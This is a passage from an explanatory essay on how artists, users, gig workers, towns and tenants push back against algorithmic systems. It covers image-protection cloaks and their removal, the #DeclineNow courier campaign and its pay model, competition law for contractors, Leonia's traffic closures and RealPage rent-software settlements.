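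The team didn't test Glaze or Nightshade. Its evidence on artistic style comes from Mist, another protection tool for artists, and is more mixed than the main result. In one experiment, the researchers trained a generator on 19 protected paintings by Van Gogh and used a classifier to identify the style of the resulting imitations. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions for 1.3% of them. After an image editor had removed the protection, the figure was 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for an earlier method designed specifically to remove it. But even then, Van Gogh was the classifier's first prediction for only 4.1% of the imitations.

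People also compared generated pictures of cats in two studies, one with fifteen participants and one with six, and three participants judged each pair. They thought more than 80% of the cats produced with the best editor fit the request better than cats from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. They also preferred these cats to those produced with LightShed or another specialised method in at least 87% of pairs. LightShed removed Mist poorly in this study.

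The weakest part of the cat study is that participants didn't rate cats generated from Mist-protected training pictures as significantly worse than cats generated from unprotected ones. With so few raters, Mist may still have had some effect, but it's unclear how much protection there was to remove.

Pleimling and colleagues then tried to design protections that would survive their own method. They ran the image editor at each step as they built the protection. For one defence against face manipulation, only 17% of the pictures stayed protected. A similar attempt with a tracing mark failed completely.

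### What an imperfect cloak is worth

In 2024 another team showed that noisy upscaling, which adds noise to a picture and has an AI model fill in the detail, could get past Glaze. Glaze's developers confirmed on their website that the method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2, and they released version 2.1 in response. They also pointed out that it destroys part of the original picture. In their tests it did the most damage to faces, textured art and high-contrast work, while the protection was easier to remove cleanly from pictures with smooth, flat colours. Martin and colleagues agree that the result depends on the style, but report that in some cases people couldn't reliably tell the cleaned pictures from the unprotected originals.

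Glaze's developers argue more broadly that security tools can be useful without being perfect. Spam filters and antivirus programs also fail sometimes, and their makers update them. Artists can likewise download new versions of Glaze and protect their pictures again.

The comparison is only partly right, because a spam filter only has to catch new spam. An artist who replaces a picture on a website protects it from the next scraper but does nothing about copies that others already have. Still, artists are in a better position than people trying to hide their faces. Their style may change, and they keep producing new work, which they can publish with a newer cloak before anyone has a copy.

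Cloaks can also make scraping more work. The added work is small for someone who wants to imitate one illustrator, because they need only a few pictures and can clean each one. A company that collects billions of images would have to check them all and clean the protected ones. It might discard the protected ones instead, which would be a success for an artist who wanted to stay out of the training data. LightShed's accurate detector could in principle help a company respect artists' wishes. The cloak would then signal refusal, much like robots.txt, except that it stays with the picture when somebody copies it to another site.

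No study described here measured whether companies discard cloaked pictures or how much extra they spend because of them, so the argument about cost is plausible but untested. The evidence against relying on a cloak to protect a picture for years is much stronger.

### What the newer protections claim

Recent work makes more cautious claims about how well cloaks protect images. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six protection methods at nine strengths on 300 artworks and found that the same setting protected some pictures well and others hardly at all. Their tool, PATINA, makes a short trial run on a picture, predicts how well each method would protect it, and recommends the weakest setting that should be enough.

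Five raters helped set the threshold for adequate protection. A picture met it if about half of a generator's imitations no longer showed the artist's style or were too distorted to use. On one measure of style, with the same limit on average visibility, using a single setting for all the artworks left 17.8% of them below the threshold, compared with 3.8% for PATINA. Among the quarter that were hardest to protect, the figures were 48.4% and 3.0%.

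PATINA's advantage is much less reassuring once the imitator tries to remove the cloak. Even with the best single method at full strength, only 54% of the artworks passed on the same measure after noisy upscaling. PATINA predicted that 48% of the artworks would fail whatever the artist did, and it was right about two thirds of those. This warning may be its most useful feature, because the artist can then decide not to post the picture.

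Kang and colleagues didn't include Glaze among the six methods, and they ran most of their tests on an image generator from 2022. They say it is unclear whether the results apply to newer designs. Even when a method passes, roughly half the imitations may still be usable.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run. They argue that models will keep responding to faint signals that people can't see, so protective patterns will remain possible as the technology changes. They may well be right, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues similarly noted that a new cloak could still have fooled the newest model they tested. But a picture published in 2026 keeps the cloak it had then, and its owner needs that cloak to keep working against later models. The survey also found that researchers had tested most protections only against opponents who made little or no effort to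 adapt.

Style protection can also be built into the image generator. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a method that weakens a protected artist's style whenever a user requests that style. This avoids the timing problem, because the operator can update the method at any time. But the operator must be willing to install it, or be required to by law.

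### Flooding an advertising profile

AdNauseam is a browser extension that spoils data by producing too much of it. Daniel Howe, Helen Nissenbaum and Mushon Zer-Aviv created it to protest against online tracking. It hides adverts from users and clicks on them in the background, so that an advertising network can't tell what interests them.

One person can benefit from an extension that clicks on adverts, even if nobody else uses it. Suppose, as an invented example, that people normally click on one advert in 200. If the extension clicks on all 200, the click that would have shown a real interest is only one among 200. The advertising network can still learn about the person from other evidence, such as their searches and the pages they visit.

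It would take a group of people to affect the advertising business as a whole, but perhaps only a small one. Suppose everyone sees 200 adverts and normally clicks on one, and one person in 200 uses the extension. That person's browser makes 200 false clicks while the other 199 people make 199 real ones, so about half of all clicks are worthless to the companies paying for them. This assumes that the network doesn't notice, but a browser that clicks on every advert is easy to spot. If the extension clicked on only one advert in ten to look more natural, about 5% of people would have to use it for the same effect.

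Google removed the AdNauseam browser extension from its Chrome Web Store in January 2017. In a test that MIT Technology Review reported in January 2021, Google's system accepted at least some of the extension's false clicks as genuine, charging the advertiser and paying the website. Google said it filters out the vast majority of such activity. The test did not show that the clicks made anyone's profile less accurate or changed how Google tracks people.

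When a false click gets through, the advertiser pays for it, even if it is a local shop with a small budget. This is displacement, since the cost of resisting Google's tracking falls on one of Google's customers. Google can prevent this by ignoring every click from a browser that uses AdNauseam. The shop then keeps its money, and the user gets much of what they wanted, because Google learns nothing from their clicks.

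## What can workers do when an algorithm sets their pay?

A delivery company can't get a meal to a customer unless a courier agrees to carry it, whereas an advertising network can manage without one person's clicks. Many times a day, an offer appears on a courier's phone with the pay and the distance, and the courier has a few seconds to accept before the app offers the order to someone else.

A courier can't see how the app sets the pay for a delivery. It may depend on the distance, how many couriers are online nearby, and how many have already turned the job down. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) cites more than 200 records from couriers for DoorDash, the largest US food-delivery company. Nearly a third of the orders paid less than the courier's basic expenses. At about 60 cents a mile for fuel and maintenance, a six-mile delivery costs the courier $3.60, so accepting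 $3 for it means losing 60 cents on half an hour of work.

### Refusing low offers together

In 2019 two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when they declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another driver for perhaps 25 cents more. They started #DeclineNow, a campaign organised in Facebook groups that asked drivers to refuse any order under $7. Drivers had to do this together, because a driver who refuses alone mostly raises the pay of whoever gets the offer next.

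Drivers in one Facebook group tested selective refusal. Those who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour, while those who turned down low-paying orders grossed $21.15. The result is encouraging for individual drivers, but it doesn't show that refusals raised the pay for any order. A driver who skips bad orders can earn more just by being free when a good one arrives.

James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, kept refusing one job from the British delivery company Deliveroo for 90 minutes, and the offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20. This was only one order, and the customer presumably waited a long time for the food.

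### A small example

Sigg and colleagues built a mathematical model of the campaign. Orders arrive one at a time, and the app offers each one to a randomly chosen available driver at a base pay, r. If the driver refuses, the app raises the pay by a fixed amount, δ, and picks again at random, possibly choosing the same driver. Members of the group refuse until the pay reaches an agreed threshold, τ. Everyone else accepts any offer.

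The pay reaches the threshold after Z = (τ − r)/δ refusals. If q is the members' share of the free drivers, a member gets the order only when the app picks members Z + 1 times in a row, which has a probability of

q^(Z + 1)

Suppose an area has three couriers, two of them members. Offers start at $4 and rise by $1 with each refusal, and the members hold out for $6. Each delivery takes half an hour.

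On a busy evening an order arrives every ten minutes, so only one courier is free at a time. If that courier is a member, the app has no other courier to offer the order to. The member refuses twice and accepts at $6. Each courier makes two deliveries an hour, so a member earns $12 and the non-member $8.

On a quiet evening, an order arrives every half hour and all three couriers are free. A member gets an order only if the app picks a member three times in a row, and the chance of that is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The non-member gets the other 70% of orders, often after a member's refusal has raised the pay.

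| Time between orders | Couriers free when an order arrives | Hourly pay with no campaign | Hourly pay, each member | Hourly pay, non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | $8.00 | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | $5.33 | $6.40 | $8.53 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | $2.67 | $1.78 | $6.67 |

With 15 minutes between orders, the members earn more than they would without a campaign, but the courier who didn't join earns even more. With 30 minutes between orders, the members would be better off accepting every order.

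Delivery costs move the turning point, because a member who misses an order also avoids the cost of the trip. If each delivery cost $3, the members would earn more than the non-member at 15 minutes ($3.20 an hour against $2.93). At 30 minutes they would earn slightly more than without a campaign, but still much less than the non-member.

### Why too many drivers spoil the plan

Sigg and colleagues proved that in their model the campaign always raises average pay across all drivers, whatever the group's size. The number of drivers determines who gets the increase. When drivers are scarce, members get all of it. With the values Sigg and colleagues chose for DoorDash, each driver makes two deliveries an hour and members get $7 a delivery instead of $4, so a member earns $6 an hour more than a non-member.

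When there are too few orders to keep every driver busy, members earn more than non-members only if the group is large and the surplus of drivers is small. Past that point, each extra driver hurts members more than non-members.

This is harder in the real campaign than in the three-courier example. Getting from $4 to $7 in steps of 25 cents takes 12 refusals, so the app has to pick a member 13 times in a row. That happens for about a quarter of orders if 90% of the free drivers are members, but for only about one order in 8,000 if half are.

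The groups of freelancers and music fans in the earlier simulations needed far fewer members because the systems they targeted learn from data. A dispatch algorithm that follows a fixed rule doesn't learn from refusals, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Contesting Algorithmic Systems* concludes that workers have "little to no leverage" over it when work is scarce. Work is often scarce, and Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a large Asian city in which between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers were available for fewer than 75 jobs.

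A group could reduce the surplus by working in shifts. Suppose 100 drivers, 80 of them members, compete in an area where 30 could handle all the orders. If the members split into four shifts, only 20 of them work at once, alongside the 20 non-members. This cuts the number of drivers on the road from 100 to 40, but it also cuts the members' share from 80% to 50%. In the simulations, only large groups benefited from this trade-off. Orders in the model also arrive at a steady rate all day, whereas people tend to order food at mealtimes, so a real group would have to persuade some members to work when there are few orders.

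The model's inputs are partly data and partly guesses. Sigg and colleagues took the $7 threshold from the campaign, the cost per mile from the US tax authority and the half-hour delivery time from the couriers' records. The 25-cent step came from drivers' posts online. They set the starting pay at $4, a middling value between DoorDash's $2 minimum and the threshold. They found no information on how many orders arrive in the area where drivers compete, so they assumed 60 an hour and varied the number of drivers from 30 to 150.

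They also assumed that the app chooses drivers at random. When they limited each offer to ten drivers, the results were similar and slightly better for members. A more doubtful assumption is that the company keeps the same rule and customers keep ordering no matter how many drivers refuse. The model is most useful for predicting when a campaign is likely to fail. Drivers can't use it to work out how much joining would pay in their own city.

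### Logging off to raise the price

Ride-hailing apps have traditionally raised fares when an area had too few drivers for its passengers, a practice Uber calls surge pricing. Drivers can fake a shortage by logging off at the same moment, waiting for the price to rise and logging back in. Drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, did this in 2019. An airport suits the tactic because drivers wait together and can talk in person, and each plane brings many passengers at once.

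Declining orders raises the price of one order at a time, whereas a surge raises prices across an area. But drivers who stay online during the shortage can take the expensive trips, so logging off to cause a surge works only if nearly every driver nearby joins in. Passengers pay the higher fares, and they had no more say over the algorithm than the drivers did.

The tactic also depends on drivers receiving the higher fare. Under the dynamic pricing that Binns and colleagues studied, drivers could create a shortage and raise the fare but get little of the extra money.

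Other tricks only move work from one worker to another. Sigg and colleagues collected 30 cases of workers and users acting together against algorithms. In one, drivers for Flex, Amazon's parcel-delivery service, hung phones in trees and synced them with their own to get an advantage in location-based job offers. Every job they won this way would otherwise have gone to another driver.

### From forum posts to strikes

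Sharing information is easier than coordinating refusals, and it helps even if few people join. Uber drivers use group chats to check whether an area that the app marks as busy really pays more. Drivers have also pooled their pay records to measure Uber's cut. On Turkopticon, people who do small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the clients who post the tasks, so that others can avoid bad clients. Shared information helps workers choose better jobs, but it doesn't raise the pay for bad ones.

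Workers can also strike over the pay itself. An early wave of strikes peaked in 2016, when couriers struck against Deliveroo in London and Foodora in Turin. A strike by app workers has the same weakness as logging off, because each driver who stays home makes working more profitable for the others. According to research that Binns and colleagues review, many gig workers also think of themselves as entrepreneurs and try to improve their own position instead of challenging the company.

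Even so, drivers seem to have become better at organising. *From Connective to Collective Action* (Wurm, Matthiesen and colleagues, 2025) used computer analysis to study more than 380,000 posts from ten years of Uberpeople.net, a drivers' forum. Early protests followed a pattern called connective action, in which people who barely know each other share messages and turn up as individuals. Later protests looked more like collective action, which relies on organisation and a common identity. As this happened, drivers went on the offensive more, and their protests became more international and attracted more press coverage.

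This helps explain how people who never share a workplace can organise. Forum posts are weaker evidence of what the protests achieved, since more coverage doesn't necessarily mean more pay. People who post on a drivers' forum may also be keener on protest than those who don't.

### Losing the account

A driver who refuses orders risks losing access to their account as well as the income from those orders. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a study of how drivers appeal account deactivations, cites earlier research that found ride-hailing companies may restrict accounts over acceptance rates, customer ratings or alleged rule-breaking. Joining a campaign like #DeclineNow lowers a driver's acceptance rate, so a company could penalise members without knowing that the campaign exists.

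The study took place in Washington State, one of the few places where drivers have a legal right to appeal. Between July 2021 and December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for representation by the drivers' union got their deactivations overturned. The union told the researchers that it had helped more than 1,400 drivers return to work and recover about $3.5 million. These results suggest that mistakes are common, and that drivers in places without a right to appeal have to accept them. The share of all deactivations that were wrong may be lower than 80%, because drivers with hopeless cases may never have appealed.

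Winning an appeal depends partly on paperwork. To calculate lost pay, the union multiplies a driver's average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation by the number of days lost. A driver who made $12,600 in those 84 days averaged $150 a day, so 40 days without work would come to $6,000, plus 12% interest. Staff used to copy the earnings from screenshots, and each report took two or three hours. FareShare, which researchers built on the FairFare pay tool, cut this to about two minutes.

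Some drivers couldn't supply screenshots because the company had locked them out of the app that held their records. Anyone planning to join a campaign would therefore be wise to save their earnings history first.

Drivers opened 178 accounts on the tool in three months, but many were wary of linking their Uber or Lyft account to outside software in case the company retaliated. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues didn't measure how often companies deactivate people for organising, so the size of that risk is unknown. Fear of retaliation can still be enough to keep people from joining, which is a problem for efforts like #DeclineNow that need many workers to take part.

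### When a joint refusal looks like price-fixing

Employees who strike for higher pay are generally safe from competition law. But many couriers and drivers are legally independent contractors, so each counts as a small business. Competition law forbids rival businesses from agreeing on prices, and drivers who agree to refuse any job under $7 appear to have agreed on a minimum price. Uber can set pay for all its drivers without this problem because it is a single company making its own decision, not an agreement between competitors.

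Employers used the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law, to stop unions from organising, so Congress passed exemptions for labour disputes in 1914 and 1932. The Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers* argues that these exemptions can protect contractors too. The 1932 law covers disputes about working conditions whether or not the two sides are employer and employee.

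The Commission relied heavily on a case from Puerto Rico. Thirty-seven jockeys refused to race, and horse owners sued them for running an illegal boycott. In 2022 the First Circuit appeals court held that the jockeys could use the exemption even if they were contractors, because they wanted higher wages and safer conditions for their own work.

Other contractors have lost. In 1965 the Fourth Circuit refused to protect horseshoers who charged an agreed price and boycotted people who didn't use union members. In 1970 the Third Circuit also refused to protect truck owners, because they wanted more profit from their equipment rather than a raise for the driver. Uber drivers supply both labour and a car, so a company could compare them to the truck owners, and they could compare themselves to the jockeys. The jockeys seem the closer match for a campaign about pay per delivery, but no court had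 decided the question for gig workers when the FTC issued its statement.

In the statement, the FTC promises only that it won't sue such workers itself, so a delivery company or another private plaintiff still could. The policy also has weak political support. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against it, according to Insights Association's *FTC Promotes Unionization of Research Subjects*, and Ferguson later became chairman of the FTC. According to the Federalist Society commentary *Parting Shots*, the policy's legal theory contradicts about a hundred years of case law. In 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission policy statement clarifying antitrust liability exemption for independent contractors* still listed the statement as adopted.

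### Bargaining rights from the states

US states can offer firmer protection, because federal competition law generally doesn't apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. Cities have more difficulty getting this immunity. Seattle gave ride-hailing drivers bargaining rights in 2015, but a federal appeals court held in 2018 that its scheme didn't qualify, partly because the state wasn't supervising it.

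Three states have since passed bargaining laws for drivers who remain contractors. The campaigns estimate that the laws cover 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts, 800,000 in California and 100,000 in Illinois (Fong, 2026, *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*). California's labour board has recognised a union for Uber and Lyft drivers (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*). In Massachusetts, thousands of drivers rallied in November 2026 while their union negotiated its first contract (CBS News, 2026, *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*).

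These laws protect bargaining through a recognised union. An informal Facebook group that refuses cheap orders probably can't rely on them.

Fong asks whether such laws legitimise Uber's business model, since the drivers still lack the minimum wage and other rights that employees have. British Columbia, Canada, took a different approach in 2023 by reclassifying platform workers as employees. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionised, and in April 2026 they won the first contract of its kind in North America. The contract covers far fewer people than the American laws, but the drivers in Massachusetts are still negotiating theirs. The US federal government, by contrast, proposed a rule in February 2026 that would make it easier for companies to treat workers as contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Labor Department announces plan to roll back Biden gig worker rule*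 (2026).

### The position in Europe

EU competition law also treats self-employed people as businesses, but it doesn't apply to collective agreements between employers and employees. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let self-employed people who work alone, including those who work through digital platforms, bargain together over pay and conditions without the Commission treating the agreement as a cartel.

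The guidelines give more limited protection to a joint refusal to work, covering it only if it is necessary and proportionate for reaching a collective agreement. Couriers who stop work to get Deliveroo to negotiate have a good argument under this test, but the argument is weaker for those who decline low-paying orders indefinitely with no negotiation in view. The guidelines also don't bind national courts.

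Becoming an employee would remove most of the difficulty. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, includes measures to help determine whether someone who works through an app is really an employee (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The directive also gives workers rights over automated decisions. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

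Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before. In a country that hasn't yet done this, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some of the late countries will use the opportunity to weaken their existing labour laws.

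## What can towns, tenants and neighbours do when they are not users?

People who live on a street that Waze uses as a shortcut lack the leverage of couriers, who can refuse orders that the delivery company needs somebody to carry. They supply Waze with little or no data, so they can't withhold data in a strike or plant a signal in it. They also have no account to close and no contract that the company might break.

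Not being users gives towns, tenants and neighbours one advantage. Amazon can close a shopper's account and Uber can deactivate a driver, but they can't use these threats against someone who has no account. Optimized systems also affect streets, homes and land, and laws covering all three protect people whether or not they use the system.

Non-users don't all want the same thing, though. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) contrasts the interests of a routing app's users with those of residents, parents, lorry drivers and local authorities. Residents put up with noise and queues, parents worry about traffic outside schools, and the authority pays to repair roads that weren't designed for so many cars.

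### How Leonia lost its closures

Leonia closed its streets partly because it had too few officers to police them. The town had 18, and its police chief told WNYC (*New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners*, 2018) that a force of more than 100 would have handled the traffic differently. Drivers who broke the new rule risked a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail, but the town's attorney told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced it. The signs and the apps' maps seem to have produced most of the rule's effect. Traffic became calmer, according to *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018), though small businesses complained of losing customers.

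When the court voided the closures in August 2018 for lack of state approval, the judge also told Leonia to take down the signs and notify Waze and other apps that the streets were open, CBS News reported.

Leonia tried again within three weeks. It split the closures into two ordinances, one for about 32 streets and one for about 23, each covering nine hours a day. The town argued that only the second needed approval, because it covered streets that meet the larger roads. The state's transport commissioner rejected both without examining the traffic evidence, relying on a legal opinion from 1955. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey told the commissioner to look at the evidence before deciding (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*, 2020).

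After this victory, the commissioner refused the town again, with more careful reasoning. Apart from the traffic counts, the commissioner objected that Leonia still relied on a report from 1998, that it had no certification from its engineer, and that the closures would create new traffic hazards. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, upheld that refusal in April 2022. By then, Leonia had spent more than four years on closures that no court had found lawful.

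According to Bariso, the state's lawyers acknowledged in the first case that towns may change speed limits without the commissioner's approval. A town that can't ban through traffic may still be able to make its streets too slow to be a useful shortcut.

### Choosing which streets to slow

Slowing every street would burden the residents, so the town has to find the few it needs to slow. Mathematicians call this problem shortest-path network interdiction. The task is to find the cheapest set of links to slow so that even the quickest route across a network takes at least a given time. Kulynych and colleagues used it as a worked example of their two-level formula, in which Waze chooses the route and the town chooses which streets to slow.

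Suppose a town has four streets between the ramp where drivers leave the highway and the ramp where they rejoin it. The town can use speed bumps and lower speed limits to make any of these streets take 50% longer to drive. The measure of the town's effort is the length of street it has to alter.

| Street | Runs between | Minutes now | Minutes if slowed | Length in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | exit ramp and square | 2 | 3 | 3 |
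| Oak | exit ramp and square | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Main | square and entry ramp | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| River | exit ramp and entry ramp | 5 | 7.5 | 8 |

On a bad morning the same stretch of highway takes five minutes. The app sends drivers through town, because Elm and Main together take four. Slowing Elm alone doesn't help, because drivers switch to Oak. Slowing both Elm and Oak brings every route up to five minutes, but requires slowing six blocks. Slowing only Main has the same effect and requires slowing four blocks, so it is the best choice.

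If the highway takes six minutes, the town has to slow all four streets, using 18 blocks. If the highway takes longer than six minutes, the town has no solution, because Elm and Main can't take longer than that.

In general form, the problem is

minimise over μ: the sum of c(x,y) × μ(x,y) over all streets

subject to: the sum of t(x,y) + μ(x,y) × Δt(x,y) along each route from a to b is at least t*

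Here (x,y) is the stretch of street from junction x to junction y, and a and b are the points where drivers enter and leave the town. μ is 1 if the town slows that stretch and 0 if it doesn't. Driving the stretch takes time t, and slowing it adds Δt and costs the town c. The highway takes time t*.

A real town has too many routes to check one by one. The usual solution is to give each junction a number, π, for the earliest time a driver could reach it. The numbers at the two ends of a street can differ by no more than the time it takes to drive that street, and the numbers at a and b must differ by at least t*. This requires one condition per street instead of one per route. In the example with Main slowed, π is 0 at the exit ramp, 2 at the square and 5 at the entry ramp, so the difference between the ramps is just large enough.

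### Results for Leonia

Kulynych and colleagues ran the calculation on a map of Leonia with 251 junctions and 661 street segments. They estimated driving times from Google Maps and the length and type of each street. Crossing the town normally takes about four minutes, and from this they calculated that Waze starts diverting drivers when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour.

If the town could make chosen segments take up to 25% longer, the highway would remain the better route until its traffic slowed to 26 mph. With increases of up to 75%, that threshold would drop to 19 mph. On a street where cars normally travel at 25 mph, taking 25% longer means driving at 20 mph, and taking 75% longer means driving at about 14 mph. A new speed-limit sign might achieve the 25% increase, but the 75% increase would probably need speed bumps, extra stop signs or slower traffic lights.

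Even before any changes, the streets of Lieusaint, a larger town in France, attracted diverted traffic only when the highway slowed to 16 mph. The 75% changes lowered that threshold to below 10 mph. The method also worked on Fremont, California, whose map has 19,313 segments.

This protection slows residents' own trips. Kulynych and colleagues measured the average travel time between every pair of points in each town, before and after the changes. The stronger changes lengthened local trips much more, and the increase was larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia. The formula accounts for this only roughly, by assigning a larger penalty to slowing longer streets. A town could instead assign a high penalty to slowing the streets that its ambulances or school buses use.

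The protection also disappears when people most need it. If traffic on the highway stops, any street where traffic still moves is quicker, whatever the town has done to it. In Leonia, the mayor's worst traffic figure was for days when the bridge jammed.

Nobody slowed any real streets in this study, which assumed that Waze always picks the quickest route. The law is also more complicated than the state's remark about speed limits suggests. New Jersey requires approval for any traffic measure that affects a state highway, including measures at a junction with the highway or within 500 feet of it. Some of the most useful streets to slow are probably near where drivers turn off the highway, so slowing them may require approval.

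### Where the traffic goes

Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would probably send cars elsewhere. Drivers might switch from Elm to Oak within the same town, or they might go through another town instead. The interdiction formula accounts for shifts within the town because it covers every route through it, but it leaves out shifts to other towns because its map ends at the town boundary.

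A protection can still be worthwhile if it moves some of the harm elsewhere. Suppose slow streets keep 1,000 cars out of one town, and 400 of them stay on the highway while 600 cut through the next town. Residential streets as a whole have 400 fewer cars, but the second town has 600 more, and its residents had no vote on the change. If the shortcut there passes a school, the total harm could rise.

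Cars that return to the highway may do less damage than the apps' advice implies. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated city traffic using route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and two other services. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank or reversed as more drivers did. Each driver can save time by following the app even when the city as a whole gains nothing.

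Towns that act separately can easily make traffic worse for each other, because slowing one town's streets makes the next town's relatively quicker. A regional authority could avoid this by planning for all the towns together. New Jersey's approval process provides some of that oversight. Leonia notified its neighbours before passing its second set of closures, and the commissioner can reject measures that burden state highways. However, the specific grounds for rejection that the appeal court listed don't include the burden on another town's side streets.

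### Rents that software recommends

Tenants have a closer relationship with the system that affects them than Leonia's residents do, because they pay the rent it helps to set. But the landlord is the customer of RealPage, the Texas company that built the software. RealPage's products predict how likely people are to apply for a flat or renew a lease, and recommend a rent to the landlord.

Tenants and governments alleged that RealPage's software let competing landlords share private data and raise rents together through an intermediary. Landlords gave the company information such as the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay, and the software used it to advise their competitors. Landlords who exchanged these figures directly and then raised rents together would risk a price-fixing case. A tenant who moves to escape a high rent may find that the next building uses the same software.

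Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026. People can claim from the $359,925,000 fund if they rented directly in a building licensed for RealPage's software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The landlords and managers who settled also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). They deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they had fixed prices.

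The payments may be modest. If a million renters claimed equal shares, each would receive at most $360 for a period of up to seven years.

### What the federal settlement changed

The federal government sued RealPage separately in August 2024. Their settlement, set out in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), has different rules for running the software and training it. When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use private data from other owners' buildings. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It may use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. RealPage also may not train its models to learn about local differences within a state.

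Other terms deal with features that could push rents up. The settlement requires the software's limit on daily changes in recommended rent to be the same percentage in both directions. If the software allowed rises of 5% but falls of only 2%, a $2,000 rent could go up to $2,100 one day but drop only to $2,058 the next. RealPage also can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations, and a court-appointed monitor can check that it complies.

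MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May. The settlement includes no admission of guilt and no financial penalty, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

That seems too dismissive of the technical changes, which outsiders could hardly have obtained any other way. But the settlement restricts how the software calculates rents and doesn't cap them. The software can still use rivals' advertised prices, because they are public. Tenants would need to compare rents before and after the change, in buildings with and without the software, to know whether they had gained anything.

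### Cities write their own bans

San Francisco banned algorithmic rent-pricing software in the summer of 2024, and Philadelphia followed that autumn. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists 14 local bans as of August 2026, one of which starts in 2027. Most target software that uses competitors' private data, but the definitions vary.

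These bans may make it easier for tenants to win. Under a typical ban, they need to show only that a landlord used a prohibited product, whereas in a price-fixing case they have to prove that landlords took part in an unlawful agreement. In San Francisco, each month of use in each home may count as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1,000. A landlord who used banned software for a year in a building of 200 flats could face 2,400 violations and penalties of up to $2.4 million. Philadelphia's tenants can choose between $2,000 per violation and three times their actual losses.

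Tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia filed suits under these laws in July and August 2026, and the city of Providence, Rhode Island, brought its own case against a landlord. These cases are too recent to show how well the bans work. Tenants still have to prove which product a building used, when, and with what data, and the landlord holds those records. Morgan Lewis, which advises landlords, points out that subscribing to RealPage doesn't prove that a building used a prohibited feature.

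It also suggests that landlords examine whether cities had the authority to pass such laws, the kind of argument that defeated Leonia. RealPage sued Berkeley, California, over its ban but dropped the case in January 2026. It did better against New York State, whose law prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated a recommended rent as commercial speech, which the US constitution protects to some extent. The state therefore had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose, and the judge thought the state would probably fail to do so.

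Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the judge called the decision close and that RealPage opposes New York's request for reconsideration. The judge's reasoning could also threaten city bans, though a law that covers only competitors' private data may have a better chance of surviving because it restricts less.

Banning landlords from using rivals' data to set rents has a clear advantage over closing roads. Closing one town's streets sends cars onto other roads, but a ban in Philadelphia doesn't raise rents in the suburbs.

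### Neighbours of AI data centres

People who have never used a chatbot may still hear an AI data centre's cooling fans, breathe exhaust from its generators or share the cost of new power lines. The data centre's owner needs land and electricity, and usually has to ask a public body for planning approval or a pollution permit. Neighbours can intervene in those decisions, preferably before construction starts.

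In Memphis, Tennessee, residents had to start opposing a data centre after it had opened. Elon Musk's company xAI opened Colossus there in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air-pollution permits. Local officials had held that temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. In spring 2025, campaigners' aerial photographs showed 35 turbines near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown.

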